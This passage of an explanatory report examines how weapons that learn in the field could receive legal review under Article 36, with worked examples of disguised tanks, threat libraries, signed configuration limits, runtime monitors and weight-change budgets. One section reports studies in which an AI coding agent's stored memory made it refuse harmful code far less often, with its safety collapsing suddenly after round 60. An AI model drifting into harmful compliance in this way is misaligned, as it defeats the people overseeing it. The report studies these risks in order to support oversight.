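Article 36 binds only the states that have joined the protocol, and the United States and Türkiye have not. The ICRC says the duty arguably extends to every state, because states are barred from using illegal weapons and so must find out which weapons are illegal. McKee and Colclough, the US Army officers who described the tyres scenario for the Lieber Institute, write that Article 36 is not generally regarded as customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states. They still think states have a responsibility to assess new weapons under other commitments, such as the promise to respect the law of armed conflict.

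The United States reviewed its weapons before the protocol existed and still does so as a matter of policy. It also has practical reasons, since a review assures commanders that a weapon is lawful and gives officials an answer when someone questions its legality. Few of the states that Article 36 does bind are known to carry out reviews.

### Which changes void an American legal opinion

Directive 2311.01, the Pentagon's policy on the law of war, requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. Under Army Regulation 27-53, the army's National Security Law Division normally reviews each weapon before soldiers receive it. McKee and Colclough explain that if soldiers later modify the weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects, the change invalidates the original legal opinion and the division must review the weapon again.

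These rules also cover semi-autonomous weapons, so a drone exempt from senior review still needs a new legal opinion if retraining substantially changes its effects.

A change to a weapon can also require one review but not the other. The need for a new senior review depends partly on the weapon's algorithms, while the army's test for a new legal opinion concerns the weapon's use and effects. If developers replaced a drone's neural network with a completely different kind that attacked the same objects and made the same mistakes, the drone might need a new senior review but probably not a new legal opinion.

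American reviewers consider whether a weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. Learning doesn't alter the warhead, so it will rarely affect the first or third question. It can affect the second. Under Additional Protocol I, a weapon is indiscriminate if troops cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. A drone that learned to attack anything with tracks would be closer to indiscriminate. If it instead became unable to recognize tanks, it would be useless, but its failure to attack them would not break the law.

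Autonomous weapons complicate the review because they take over part of the work of choosing targets. The lawyer William Boothby argued in 2018 that reviewers should therefore also check whether troops using such a weapon can comply with the rules on individual attacks. There is no agreed standard for this. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required a "reasonable belief" that a target was lawful, at least two states require "reasonable certainty" from their troops, and some lawyers want machines to perform at least as well as a trained human. None of these translates easily into an error rate such as 0.1%, so reviewers may struggle to say what standard a weapon met before it learned anything, let alone whether it still meets that standard after learning.

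### Can a weapon make itself new?

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons. Under the ICRC guide, these include any existing weapon "modified in a way that alters its function", and also any weapon modified after it has passed a review. The second category sets no minimum size for the modification, so read literally it would cover all 1,500 versions that 50 learning drones produce in a month. States known to review weapons, including Britain, generally count a modified weapon as new only if its behaviour has changed in a way that may matter legally.

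The guide was presumably written with changes made by engineers in mind, but its wording doesn't depend on who makes the change. The purpose of the review, which is to find unlawful effects before anyone suffers them, doesn't depend on that either. If a drone mistakes a bus for an army lorry, the passengers are in the same danger whether the drone's weights were changed by a programmer or by the drone itself.

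Lawyers must assess what a drone might learn either in advance, as part of the first review, or later, as a modification. A manufacturer could object that Article 36 applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon, and that a state does none of these when its drone changes its own weights in flight. On this view, the state adopted a drone that learns, and lawyers have already reviewed it. But if the weapon that the state adopted includes everything the drone might learn, the first review had to cover all of it.

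Some practising lawyers already take a broad view of when an ordinary software update makes a weapon new. Pump Court Chambers, a group of English barristers, advises weapons developers that a system can become legally new if an update changes how it selects or engages targets, or if the same software is used against a different class of target. The chambers says the exact threshold is unsettled. Its article also advertises legal advice to developers, so its warnings about delay and cost warrant some caution, but its reading of "new" is close to the ICRC's.

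### Reviewing everything a weapon might learn

Assessing all the learned behaviour in advance would fit Article 36 best. In 2023, researchers examining legal reviews of weapons that learn *in situ* wrote that reviewers would have to study the learning algorithm, anticipate everything the weapon might meet that could change it, predict each change, and be confident that all the resulting behaviour was lawful. The researchers thought this might be impossible for all but the most tightly constrained weapons.

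A rough calculation shows that reviewers could not check every possible learning history individually. Suppose a drone meets one of ten kinds of scene each day, and each kind changes its model differently. After 30 days, it could have had any of $10^{30}$ different histories. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 32 trillion years to check them all. Many histories would lead to nearly the same behaviour, so reviewers might be able to assess them in groups, but only if they knew which differences mattered.

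Support has therefore grown for reviewing learning weapons repeatedly after they enter service. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, is one of the bodies associated with this idea. Repeated reviews could also help commanders comply with Article 57 of the protocol, which requires them to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military objectives.

A legal review is supposed to come before use, but a weapon that learns can change between reviews. If lawyers examine a drone every Monday and on Wednesday it learns to attack green buses, it can go on attacking them for five days before the next review. The 2023 researchers concluded that periodic reviews can satisfy Article 36 only if reviewers assess both what the weapon does now and everything it might reasonably learn before the next review, and are sufficiently certain that it won't learn anything else by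 then.

The time between reviews then depends on how fast the weapon can change. The toy recogniser gives a green bus 1 point for its paint and deducts 1.5, for a total of $-0.5$ and a score of 0.38, so the drone does not attack it. If the points and the deduction can each change by at most 0.05 a day, the total can rise by up to 0.10 a day. It could reach zero on the fifth day, for a score of 0.5, and the drone might attack. A weekly review would be too late. If the limit were 0.03 a day, the total could not reach zero until the ninth day, so a weekly review would be early enough to catch this mistake.

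The calculation is not so easy for a real detector. Nguyen and colleagues' drone detector lost most of its accuracy while its weights barely changed, so reviewers could not have used a limit on the weights to decide when a new review was due. They would need a limit on the weapon's behaviour instead, and some reason to believe that the weapon would stay within it.

The researchers also made the lawful scope for learning depend on legal risk, which seems sensible. A weapon that searches for warships far from shipping lanes could reasonably learn for longer between reviews than one that searches for vehicles near villages, because fewer of its possible mistakes would kill civilians. But neither Article 36 nor the researchers' proposal sets a level of risk at which learning has to stop.

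Even with a well-chosen interval between reviews, lawyers and technical experts would still need access to weapons in a combat zone, and they would have to examine every weapon if each had learned separately. SIPRI's 2017 survey mentions research on systems that report what they have learned so that users can tell whether a new review might be needed. Such reports could reduce the number of inspections, provided they described changes in behaviour and didn't just list changed weights.

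### Better at the same job, or a different weapon?

To avoid a full review after every update, the 2023 researchers distinguished between *optimising* behaviour and *modifying* it. A weapon optimises when it finds a better way to pursue an unchanged goal. In their example, a weapon that locates and shoots targets learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving one, but its task stays the same.

A weapon that has learned can avoid a new review only if its goal is unchanged and the improvement doesn't increase the risk of unlawful behaviour. If the weapon learned to fire at targets closer to civilians than the original reviewers had expected, it would need another review even if it hit its targets more often. It would also need one if it created a new type of risk to civilians. Lawyers would then have to reconsider whether the state was still taking all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians.

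The tyres example is harder to classify than the moving target. Suppose a drone approved for attacking tanks learns to recognise them despite the tyres. Its unchanged goal suggests that this is optimisation, but whether it is depends on what else the drone now attacks. The table gives invented results for the original version and three versions that learning might produce. Each version encounters 100 tanks with tyres and 1,000 farm vehicles, some of which also carry tyres.

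| Version | Disguised tanks attacked | Farm vehicles attacked | Farm vehicles attacked per 100 tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 30 | 1 | 3.3 |
| A | 85 | 1 | 1.2 |
| B | 85 | 2 | 2.4 |
| C | 85 | 5 | 5.9 |

Version A has optimised, because it finds more tanks without endangering more civilians. Version C has become much more dangerous to farmers and needs a new review.

Version B is harder to classify. It attacks twice as many farm vehicles as the original, so on a strict reading it needs a new review. But it attacks fewer of them for each tank it finds, so an army that had to destroy a certain number of tanks might harm fewer civilians by using it. Lawyers would have to decide whether to measure the risk in total or per tank found, and the distinction between optimising and modifying doesn't settle that.

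They would also have to find out which version they had. The drone has no correct labels, so in its own data all three versions appear to have learned to recognise more tanks. In 10,000 trials with farm vehicles, version A would make about 10 mistakes on average and version B about 20. Testers would need roughly that many trials to tell A from B with reasonable reliability, more than three times the 3,000 that supported the original approval. Applying the distinction, which was meant to show when a review is unnecessary, can therefore take more testing than the first review did.

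A more basic problem is that learning can change what a weapon attacks even if its stated goal stays the same. In the example of the moving target, the aiming software can change while the software that chooses targets does not. But a recogniser has no separate definition of a tank to hold constant, because the weights that learning changes also determine what it treats as a tank. A drone could therefore keep the goal "attack tanks" in its configuration while gradually coming to treat ambulances as tanks.

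So the distinction works best for navigation, aiming and flight control, where learning doesn't have to affect the choice of target, and works badly for recognition, where learning is wanted because the enemy uses disguises.

Boothby, by contrast, considered it acceptable for a weapon to learn to detect civilians more reliably, but not to loosen limits that reflect the law on targeting. For kinds of learning between these extremes, he wanted tests to establish whether every possible outcome would be lawful. A designer could keep to acceptable learning by letting the drone learn only reasons not to attack. But such a drone would never learn to attack a tank covered in tyres, because that means attacking something it previously left alone.

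### What happens between reviews

Suppose lawyers review a drone on Monday and schedule the next review for a week later. On Wednesday, the drone starts to mistake farm trailers loaded with tyres for tanks. Under the 2023 proposal, the lawyers should have foreseen this possibility on Monday and either judged it lawful, which would be hard to justify, or required a limit that prevented it. If they missed it, the proposal provides no further protection until the next review, unless someone adds a check during use.

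Vestner and Rossi described such a check in 2021 and reported growing support for it. Before deployment, officials would certify the weapon for a limited set of scenarios and acknowledge that their tests were incomplete. Developers would then monitor the weapon continuously while it operated and report to regulators, who could have it re-evaluated or corrected. In principle, this *runtime verification* could detect the mistake on Wednesday and stop the drone before it attacked.

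That depends on what the monitoring can measure. A monitor could easily detect that a drone had left its permitted area. It would have more trouble detecting that the drone had mistaken a trailer for a tank, because that would require a better recogniser than the drone's own, or a human who could see the picture. If it measured only the drone's confidence, it might report nothing unusual. If it detected the mistake only from the wreckage, the review would have failed to prevent that attack, though it might prevent a similar one later. Jamming could also stop the monitor's reports from reaching anyone.

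McKee and Colclough are more concerned about how long lawyers take. They argue that a centralised army review cannot keep pace with tactical innovation and suggest three changes:

- Legal advisers in units could write preliminary reviews, which senior lawyers would approve later as the weapon matured.
- Headquarters could review a base system once and let lawyers in the theatre of war review modifications to it.
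- A streamlined board at the National Security Law Division could decide urgent cases first, with AI helping to sort them.

They also want the army to define "substantial modification" more strictly and to decide when retraining on new enemy tactics requires another review. The second suggestion would work well in the case of the tyres, as long as the retraining happens at a depot. Headquarters would already have approved a drone that attacks tanks, and a lawyer in the theatre could review one new version and its test results, perhaps on the same day.

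But the lawyer can review only what someone submits. If the drone changes itself on Wednesday, no engineer has a new version to submit, and delegation helps only after somebody notices the mistake. Requiring each drone to wait for permission before using new weights would solve this but could overwhelm the lawyer. If 50 drones each produced one version a day and each review took 20 minutes, the reviews would take almost 17 hours a day, even if somebody else had already done the testing.

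Local lawyers may also find it harder to refuse an update when their own commander needs it that afternoon. But they know the terrain and the local civilian traffic, so they might be the first to think of trailers loaded with tyres. This fits Buchan's (2026) argument in *Artificial intelligence and the article 36 legal review* that reviews should be a "dyadic process" that can help inform commanders how to use AI lawfully. Lawyers might, for example, advise keeping a learning weapon away from farms until someone has tested what it learned.

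Pump Court Chambers would have the developer do more of the work by supplying, with each release, a record of what had changed and test results showing that the new version was still lawful. This could make a review much faster, but a weapon that learned on its own would have to produce its own evidence, and the people relying on that evidence would need an independent way to check it.

### What the Red Cross and governments want

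An unpredictable weapon can be unlawful even if it has not yet caused unlawful harm. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) concludes that using a weapon whose behaviour and effects people cannot sufficiently foresee "would most likely be unlawful". Users must also be able to limit the weapon's effects and trace them to the people responsible.

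Their conclusion does not rule out all learning, because "sufficiently" allows some uncertainty. They also note that states and experts disagree about what the law of armed conflict requires. Some think it concerns only the effects of an attack, so any combination of people and machines is acceptable if the effects are lawful. Others think it also requires human judgement. A reliable limit on what a drone may learn could be enough under the first view, but under the second a human might still have to assess what it had learned.

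The ICRC wants a new treaty to require that autonomous weapons be predictable. In August 2026, its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep a draft prohibition on using autonomous weapons whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also supported requirements that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and that states test them in realistic and varied environments. The ICRC would add a rule restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This rule would prevent a commander from approving a civilian bus as a target because it was carrying soldiers, though a drone could still mistake a bus for a tank.

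The working paper was addressed to a group of government experts who spent three years discussing autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls on states to ensure that a weapon cannot make significant changes to its own mission parameters unless a human intervenes, and it names real-time machine learning as one way such changes could happen. It also calls on states to review modifications that significantly affect a weapon's anticipated effects or how it identifies, selects and engages targets. It doesn't specify who has to make the modification, so changes the weapon makes itself could count.

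The effect on the tyres depends on what "mission parameter" means, which the draft does not define. If it means an instruction such as "attack tanks in this area until noon", a drone could learn to recognise disguised tanks, or to mistake ambulances for tanks, without changing that instruction. If mission parameters include the learned features that define a target, any significant learning by the recogniser would need human intervention.

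By September 2026, the experts were discussing firmer language. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) welcomed a provision under which only a human could change a system's "target and mission parameters". The mention of targets makes the broader reading easier to defend. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, the chair replaced words such as "substantially" with "material" because he found them unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" is not obviously clearer, because someone still has to decide, for example, how many farm vehicles a drone can mistake for tanks before the change is material.

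According to another United Nations transcript, the chair also explained that the group described autonomous weapons by what a system could do rather than what its designers intended. Under this description, a drone that unexpectedly learned to select its own targets would count as autonomous. The group's approach differs from the US exemption for semi-autonomous weapons.

Few governments have said in public how they would treat a weapon that learns. Australia told the experts that it broadly supported the September draft. Britain wanted the text to be legally and operationally sound and expected lawyers and technical experts to keep discussing its principles. Neither mentioned learning in these initial reactions. Australia has shared information about its weapons reviews with other states, and Britain has convened a forum on the subject, so both may have more detailed views than they gave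 in those reactions.

Türkiye was more specific, and understood the provision on mission parameters to allow autonomous functions within limits that a human had authorised beforehand, including for self-protection and navigation. It also insisted that each state should conduct legal reviews under its own obligations, which for Türkiye do not include Article 36. Its reading of the provision could allow a weapon to learn within approved limits, though Türkiye did not mention learning either.

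The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, as a later United Nations transcript records. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) described it as "significantly watered down". In November, the convention's member states failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, partly because the United States and Russia opposed it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). They instructed the experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028 and postponed deciding whether it would be binding. For now, a state that wants to field a learning weapon has to decide for itself, under Article 36 or its own policy, how much the weapon may change before lawyers examine it again.

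## Can the weights stay frozen while other settings change?

The most cautious way to adapt a weapon in the field is to freeze its model's weights and let authorised people change other settings within approved limits. Air forces already update electronic-warfare equipment in much the same way. A hash check can still confirm that the weights have not changed, but changing a setting can alter what a weapon attacks as much as retraining can, so the settings need their own approval.

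### Who may change what

The scheme adds a few steps to a fixed-version approval:

1. Testers, lawyers and officials approve one set of weights and record its hash.
2. Developers list every setting that people may change later. Everything else stays frozen, including the program that enforces the limits.
3. The approvers give each setting a range of allowed values and name the person who may change it.
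4. That person signs each new configuration with a secret key. The weapon refuses any configuration that lacks a valid signature or contains a value outside its range.
5. A log records the old and new values, the person, the time, the reason and the hash of the new configuration.

For a drone that attacks armoured vehicles, the list might include these settings (the limits are invented):

| Setting | Allowed values | Who may change it |
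|---|---|---|
| Detection threshold | 0.75 to 0.95 | The unit's weapons officer |
| Search area | Any part of the approved theatre without a town in it | The mission commander |
| Target list | Vehicle types that the model recognised reliably in tests | Theatre headquarters, after legal advice |
| Flight time | Up to 40 minutes | The mission commander |

Before a mission, the hash of the weights must match exactly, but the configuration only needs a valid signature and values within their ranges. Two drones with thresholds of 0.78 and 0.90 can both pass. If one of them later hits the wrong vehicle, investigators need its logged configuration as well as the weights to reproduce the mistake.

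### Threat libraries

Electronic-warfare units already change data without changing the program. An aircraft's receiver measures properties of incoming radar signals, such as frequency and pulse spacing, and compares them with a *threat library*, a file that describes known radars. Suppose an entry assigns signals between 3.0 and 3.2 gigahertz to a certain air-defence radar. If the enemy retunes the radar to 3.4 gigahertz, the program finds no match until an engineer adds the new frequency to the entry.

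American F-35 fighters had a similar problem over Eastern Europe in 2022, according to Defense News' *The US Air Force sent F-35s to defend NATO* (2023). Colonel Craig Andrle described a jet that did not identify an S-300 air-defence system, although intelligence had reported one there. He thought the system might be using a war reserve mode, a way of operating that an army keeps hidden until needed. The jet flagged the object, and troops updated the data and loaded it back into the aircraft. This is a close real-world parallel to the tyres on the tanks, except that the jet alerted people to the unidentified object.

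The Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021), a manual that US Air Force units must follow, describes how such an update happens. Analysts, or programs that flag unusual signals, detect that a radar has changed. A reprogramming centre works out how much the change matters and may decide that pilots only need new tactics. If the library has to change, engineers build a new file and test it in a laboratory, with real equipment, a simulation or an engineering analysis. They also test it in flight if necessary. A higher command then authorises units to load the file, and each unit reports back within three working days of finishing.

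In a combat emergency, the centre works around the clock and aims to release a change within 24 hours of confirming the need for it. The goal for urgent changes is 72 hours, and routine changes wait for the next scheduled batch. The centre releases emergency data before testing whether it works with the ground equipment that loads and checks it, but always runs that test on changes to the program itself.

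Actual updates can take much longer. The F-35's library is part of a larger *mission data file*, which normally takes three months to produce, according to NAVAIR's *NAWCWD Team Delivers F-35 MDF in Record Time* (2024). When a Marine Corps squadron went to the Middle East earlier than planned, the team finished its file in six weeks, two weeks after the squadron had arrived. For Ukraine's F-16s, American specialists needed two weeks to understand an unfamiliar system before they could develop and test a file with partner countries, according to the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *Dominate the spectrum*. The wing's commander said that units used to reprogram perhaps once or twice a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*.

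If the enemy changes something every 30 days, a 72-hour update leaves the library out of date 10% of the time, and a six-week update leaves it out of date all the time. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Marines' file contained more than 100 intelligence updates and design features, while an emergency change might correct one entry. But it shows that an update can be slow even if nobody changes the program.

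The Air Force is trying to speed this up. Aronson (2023), in *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming*, describes a wartime process in which specialists use a risk matrix to balance speed against a full technical review and then tell commanders how much risk remains. Trimble, in *Rapid Electronic Warfare Update System Set For F-35 Test*, reported plans for updates within hours of detecting a new radar signal.

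Retraining can also be fast. Lockheed Martin (2026) tested an F-35 with an AI model that helped identify the sources of radar and other signals. Engineers labelled new signals with an automated tool, retrained the model within minutes and loaded it for the next flight. Retraining produced new weights, so it would not count as a change of settings. The company's announcement doesn't mention any test between the retraining and the next flight. Most of the delay in updating a weapon probably comes from analysis, testing and delivery, which take time whether people change a library or a model.

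### When the library decides what to attack

A wrong entry in an F-35's library misleads a pilot, who may still notice the mistake. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars, has no pilot to notice such a mistake. Its manufacturer, IAI, calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" in the brochure *HARPY* (2025).

Before launch, an operator chooses the area where the Harpy will circle. The Harpy then searches for signals in frequency bands that people specified beforehand, as *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* explains, and dives at the source when it finds a match. To find a match, it consults what CSIS describes as an onboard library of enemy radars. If the targeted radar switches off, the Harpy can abandon the attack and go back to circling.

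CEPA, a Washington think tank, considers the Harpy's behaviour predictable because it cannot learn or change the rules of its mission. Its behaviour is predictable as long as its library of radar signals is right. Suppose someone adds a frequency band that a civilian airport's radar also uses. The program and its hash would stay the same, but the Harpy might now attack the airport. Even a correct entry identifies only a type of signal, not whether there are civilians next to the radar.

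The Harpy is therefore a good precedent for a weapon that adapts without learning, but not for treating changes to its data as minor. Under the Air Force manual, a change to mission data alone does not count as a modification of the aircraft, so it requires no modification proposal. That is reasonable for a warning receiver, but a new library entry in an autonomous weapon changes the intended targets, so it could require a senior review under the Department of Defense's directive.

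### Twenty tanks and a thousand civilian vehicles

A threshold can affect what a weapon attacks as much as the target list does, even though it looks more like a technical detail. The table gives illustrative results for a drone that searches an area with 20 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, using the same weights at two thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks marked as tanks | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
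| Civilian vehicles marked as tanks | 3 of 1,000 | 40 of 1,000 |
| Share of marked vehicles that really are tanks | 80% | 31% |
| Hash of the weights | The approved one | The approved one |

With the threshold at 0.50 instead of 0.80, the drone finds six more tanks but also marks 37 more civilian vehicles. The marked vehicles go from mostly tanks to mostly civilian, and an autonomous weapon could attack any of them. An inspector who checked only the weights would find nothing wrong at either threshold.

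A test could easily miss this. On a test range with 100 tanks and 100 civilian vehicles, the same drone with a threshold of 0.50 would mark 90 tanks and 4 civilian vehicles, so 96% of its marks would be right. The model is equally accurate in the search area, but a larger share of its marks there would be wrong because there are 50 civilian vehicles for every tank. A threshold that is acceptable on an empty plain may therefore be far too low near a town, and approvers should set limits on the threshold according to the kind of place where the drone will fly.

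In the earlier example, retraining raised the number of farm vehicles a drone attacked from one per thousand to five, and that increase was enough to call for a new legal review. Here, an officer raises the error rate from three per thousand to 40 by changing one number. If retraining needs tests and signatures because it might harm civilians, this change needs them too.

Testers can evaluate a range of thresholds with one set of trials. Frozen weights give the same image the same score every time, so testers can record the scores and calculate the results for any threshold. Raising the threshold never marks additional vehicles, so if the number of civilian vehicles marked is acceptable at the lowest threshold in the range, it is acceptable at all the others. The approvers could then permit thresholds from 0.75 to 0.95, for example, and require a new approval for anything lower.

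### Add-on modules, stored examples and memory

A threshold is set on a scale, so an approver can permit a range of values. Developers can also change a model's behaviour with files that leave the original weights unchanged, but these files have no useful scale on which to set such a range.

An **add-on module** can change how the model scores anything, including vehicles unrelated to the reason for adding it. Even a small correction to a single layer can contain 65,536 numbers, and no officer could judge whether a particular value of one of them was safe. It makes more sense to treat each module as part of the model, with its own hash and its own tests alongside the original weights.

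A military could still let units choose from several tested modules. Suppose it approves one for snow, one for desert and one for half-hidden vehicles. Including the model with no module, testers would have four versions to examine if a drone may use only one module at a time, or eight if it may use any combination. Choosing a tested module would then count as changing a setting, unlike training a new one.

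An **example library** is harder to inspect than a threat library. Some recognisers convert each image into a list of numbers and give it the label of the most similar stored example. In a toy version with one number per image, a stored tank is at 10 and a stored lorry is at 2. A bus at 5 is closer to the lorry, so the drone leaves it alone. If someone then stores a farm trailer at 6 and mislabels it "tank", the bus is closer to the trailer, so the drone treats the bus as a tank too, even though the two vehicles look quite different.

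An engineer can read a threat library and check whether a civilian radar uses the same frequency as a listed threat. The numbers in an example library are much less informative, because each depends on what the frozen model learned. Reviewers can look at the stored pictures and labels, but they have to run tests to find out which new images will match them. People can run these tests if they add the examples at a depot and sign the finished library. If the weapon adds its own examples in flight, an approver should treat this like on-platform learning, even though the weights stay frozen.

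**Memory and instructions** cause similar problems in language models. Users can change a model's behaviour with a written instruction, and some systems store notes from earlier tasks and reread them later. These models are more likely to help plan a mission than to run on a small drone and recognise tanks, but they could still influence which targets a weapon looks for.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports how such notes affected a programming agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent summarised its experience into strategies and used them when asked for harmful code. It refused 45% less often than before, and the success rate of the harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In another experiment, an inspection at round 50 would have found nothing unusual, because the agent's safety stayed stable until round 60. It then suddenly collapsed, apparently because of particular events in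 the agent's experience.

*MemEvoBench* (2026) also found that language-model agents became substantially less safe when misleading information accumulated in their memories. Fixed warnings in the agents' instructions did not provide enough protection. None of these agents controlled a weapon, and a refusal to write harmful code is very different from a refusal to attack an ambulance. But the experiments show that a system can become much less safe while every weight stays the same.

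For a weapon, the simplest safeguard is to erase such memory after each mission and allow only instructions from a tested list. Free text has no minimum or maximum, so an approver cannot limit it to a range. For example, the short instruction "Attack vehicles carrying tyres" looks harmless but would add many farm trailers to the target list.

### Ten settings, five values each

Suppose a weapon has ten settings and each can take five values. The number of possible configurations is

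$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625.$$

A tester who starts from the normal configuration and changes one setting at a time would examine only $1 + 10 \times 4 = 41$ configurations. These tests would show what each setting does alone but miss any problem that appears only when two or more settings change together.

The drone in the threshold example marked a vehicle after a single frame. Suppose it normally requires two frames to agree, and its errors in the two frames are independent. The table shows how many of the 1,000 civilian vehicles it would then mark as tanks on average.

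| | Two frames must agree | One frame is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.80 | 0.009 | 3 |
| Threshold 0.50 | 1.6 | 40 |

If the approvers accept up to five marked civilian vehicles, both changes pass when testers try them separately. A unit might then lower the threshold to find more tanks, and an officer might switch to a single frame because the drone reacts too slowly. Each change is within its approved range, but together they produce a drone that marks 40 civilian vehicles. Successive frames look alike and tend to produce the same mistakes, so requiring two frames would help less in practice than it does in the table.

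Testing every configuration is infeasible. At 3,000 trials each, it would take about 29 billion trials and cost $293 million even at one cent per simulated trial. Testers could cover every pair of settings with far fewer trials. Ten settings form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125 combinations. Every configuration covers 45 of these at once, so a few dozen well-chosen configurations can cover them all. That would catch the problem with the threshold and the frames, but not necessarily one that depends on three settings.

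Some settings can only make the drone more or less willing to attack. Testers can set all of these to their loosest values and test that one configuration. In the example, they would find the 40 civilian vehicles immediately, and the approvers could narrow the ranges until the loosest configuration passed. This shortcut doesn't work for maps, modules or example libraries, which have no loosest value.

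The most practical solution is probably to approve a few complete configurations instead of ten separate ranges. A unit might choose among five profiles, such as "open plain" and "near farms", with every setting fixed in each. Testers would need 15,000 trials for all five. The unit could not fine-tune its weapons, but every configuration it could legally use would have been tested.

### What a new setting can do about the tyres

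An officer could lower the threshold until the drone recognised the tyre-covered tank again, but the drone would then also mark every tractor that scores higher than that tank. Changing the threshold moves the dividing line between tanks and other vehicles without changing the order of their scores, which the weights determine.

Other settings can make the low threshold less dangerous. A commander could restrict the drone to an area where reconnaissance has found no farm vehicles, and shorten the flight so that few have time to arrive. The unit could also switch the drone to a mode in which an operator selects each target and the software only follows it. That would deal with the tyres quite well, but it would require a radio link and a person for every attack. If the approved menu includes a module for half-hidden vehicles, the unit could use that too, although testers may never have tried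 it on tyres.

Adding pictures of the disguised tanks to an example library might also work, if the frozen model can distinguish them from other objects. Updating the F-35's data helps when its receiver already measures what the enemy has changed, such as a frequency. But a frozen image model may not measure anything that distinguishes a tank covered in tyres from a trailer full of tyres.

Testers can find out fairly quickly whether the frozen model can distinguish tanks from trailers by running new pictures of both through it and comparing the numbers it produces. If the numbers for tanks and trailers form separate groups, a few stored examples may be enough to tell them apart. If the groups overlap, no threshold or example will separate them reliably, and the developers have to change the weights unless another sensor can tell the two apart.

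## Can a weapon be approved to learn within set limits?

If a frozen model can't tell disguised tanks from trailers under any settings, its weights have to change. An *adaptation envelope* would let the weapon change them itself, within limits that people approved beforehand. NASA flew a fighter jet in roughly this way about twenty years ago, with a neural network that learned in flight. But the limits that protected the jet were on angles, speeds and forces, which instruments can measure, unlike the lawfulness of a target. An envelope can therefore control where and when a learning weapon fires much better than what it fires at.

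### What the approval would cover

The approvers would sign the starting version of the model, the limits, and a program that enforces the limits and that the learning part cannot alter. Once the weapon learns, its weights no longer match any signed hash, so an inspector would instead confirm that the enforcement program is the approved one and that the current weights pass its checks.

The limits can apply to the weights, to the model's answers on a fixed set of test images, or to the weapon's actions:

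| Limit on | What the check covers | When | What does the checking | On a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Whether the new weights lie inside an approved region | Before an update takes effect | A short frozen program that compares numbers | Reject the update, or move the weights back inside the region |
| Test answers | How the new version labels stored images | Before an update takes effect, and again before a mission | A frozen test program with the correct answers | Reject the update, or return to the approved version if the version in use fails |
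| Actions | The next command, along with position, speed and time | Many times a second during use | A runtime monitor | Override the command, hand control to a backup, or stop engaging |

Rejecting an update does little harm, because the weapon keeps the last version that passed. Returning to the approved version also erases what the weapon has learned about recognising disguises. Stopping all engagements protects bystanders best, but a ship's crew may die if its missile defences hold their fire. Aircraft designers lack this option, because an aircraft can't simply stop flying.

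### A budget for changing the weights

A *linear classifier* shows how a limit on weights works. It describes an object by a list of numbers $x$, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and subtracts a fixed amount to get a score. If the score is above zero, the classifier labels the object a tank. The *margin* $m$ is the score's distance from zero.

An update that changes the weights by $\Delta w$ changes the score by $\Delta w \cdot x$. This can never exceed the size of the weight change times the size of the input, where size means the square root of the sum of the squares. The decision therefore cannot flip as long as

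$$\|\Delta w\| \, \|x\| < m.$$

With a margin of 0.5 and an input of size 10, the weights can move by less than $0.5/10 = 0.05$. No test is necessary after such an update, whatever data the weapon learned from, even if an enemy poisoned that data. The program has to measure the total change from the approved weights, because small nightly updates can add up.

This budget is safe but crude. Suppose two numbers describe each object, the weights are 0.005 and 0.06, and the deduction is 0.9. Learning then raises the first weight by 0.1.

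| Object | Its two numbers | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank covered in tyres | 8 and 6 | −0.50 | 0.30 |
| Trailer loaded with tyres | 0 and 10 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Tractor | 10 and 0 | −0.85 | 0.15 |

All three inputs have size 10. If the approvers want to protect the trailer, the budget is $0.3/10 = 0.03$. Recognising the disguised tank takes a change of at least 0.05, so the budget rules out any update that would achieve it. A program that checked the trailer's own score would have accepted this update, because the score stays at −0.30, and the weapon would now recognise the tank.

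It would also attack the tractor. If the approvers had put the tractor on the list of protected objects, the program would have rejected the update but accepted a rise of 0.07, which is enough for the weapon to recognise the tank without attacking either farm vehicle. A more precise check therefore lets the weapon learn more but protects only the objects on the list. The cruder budget can also fail to protect an untested object, because that object's margin may be much smaller than the margins used to set the budget.

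### Why the guarantee weakens in deep networks

In a deep network, signals pass through many layers, and each layer can enlarge a change made in an earlier one. Suppose nine layers follow the first and each can at most double a signal. A change in the first layer could grow by a factor of $2^9 = 512$ before it reached the score, so the budget of 0.05 would allow a first-layer change of only about 0.0001. Most changes would grow far less, so the limit would block much harmless learning. A looser limit would allow more learning but guarantee nothing, as Nguyen and colleagues' drone detector showed.

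*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a better method. It calculates a lower and an upper limit for every weight, so that the network keeps a required accuracy on reserved test data as long as all its weights stay within their limits. If training pushes a weight past its limit, the program moves it back. The guarantee covers every set of weights within the limits, so it holds for any training data and any learning algorithm. Checking a set of limits takes at most four times as much computing as running the network normally.

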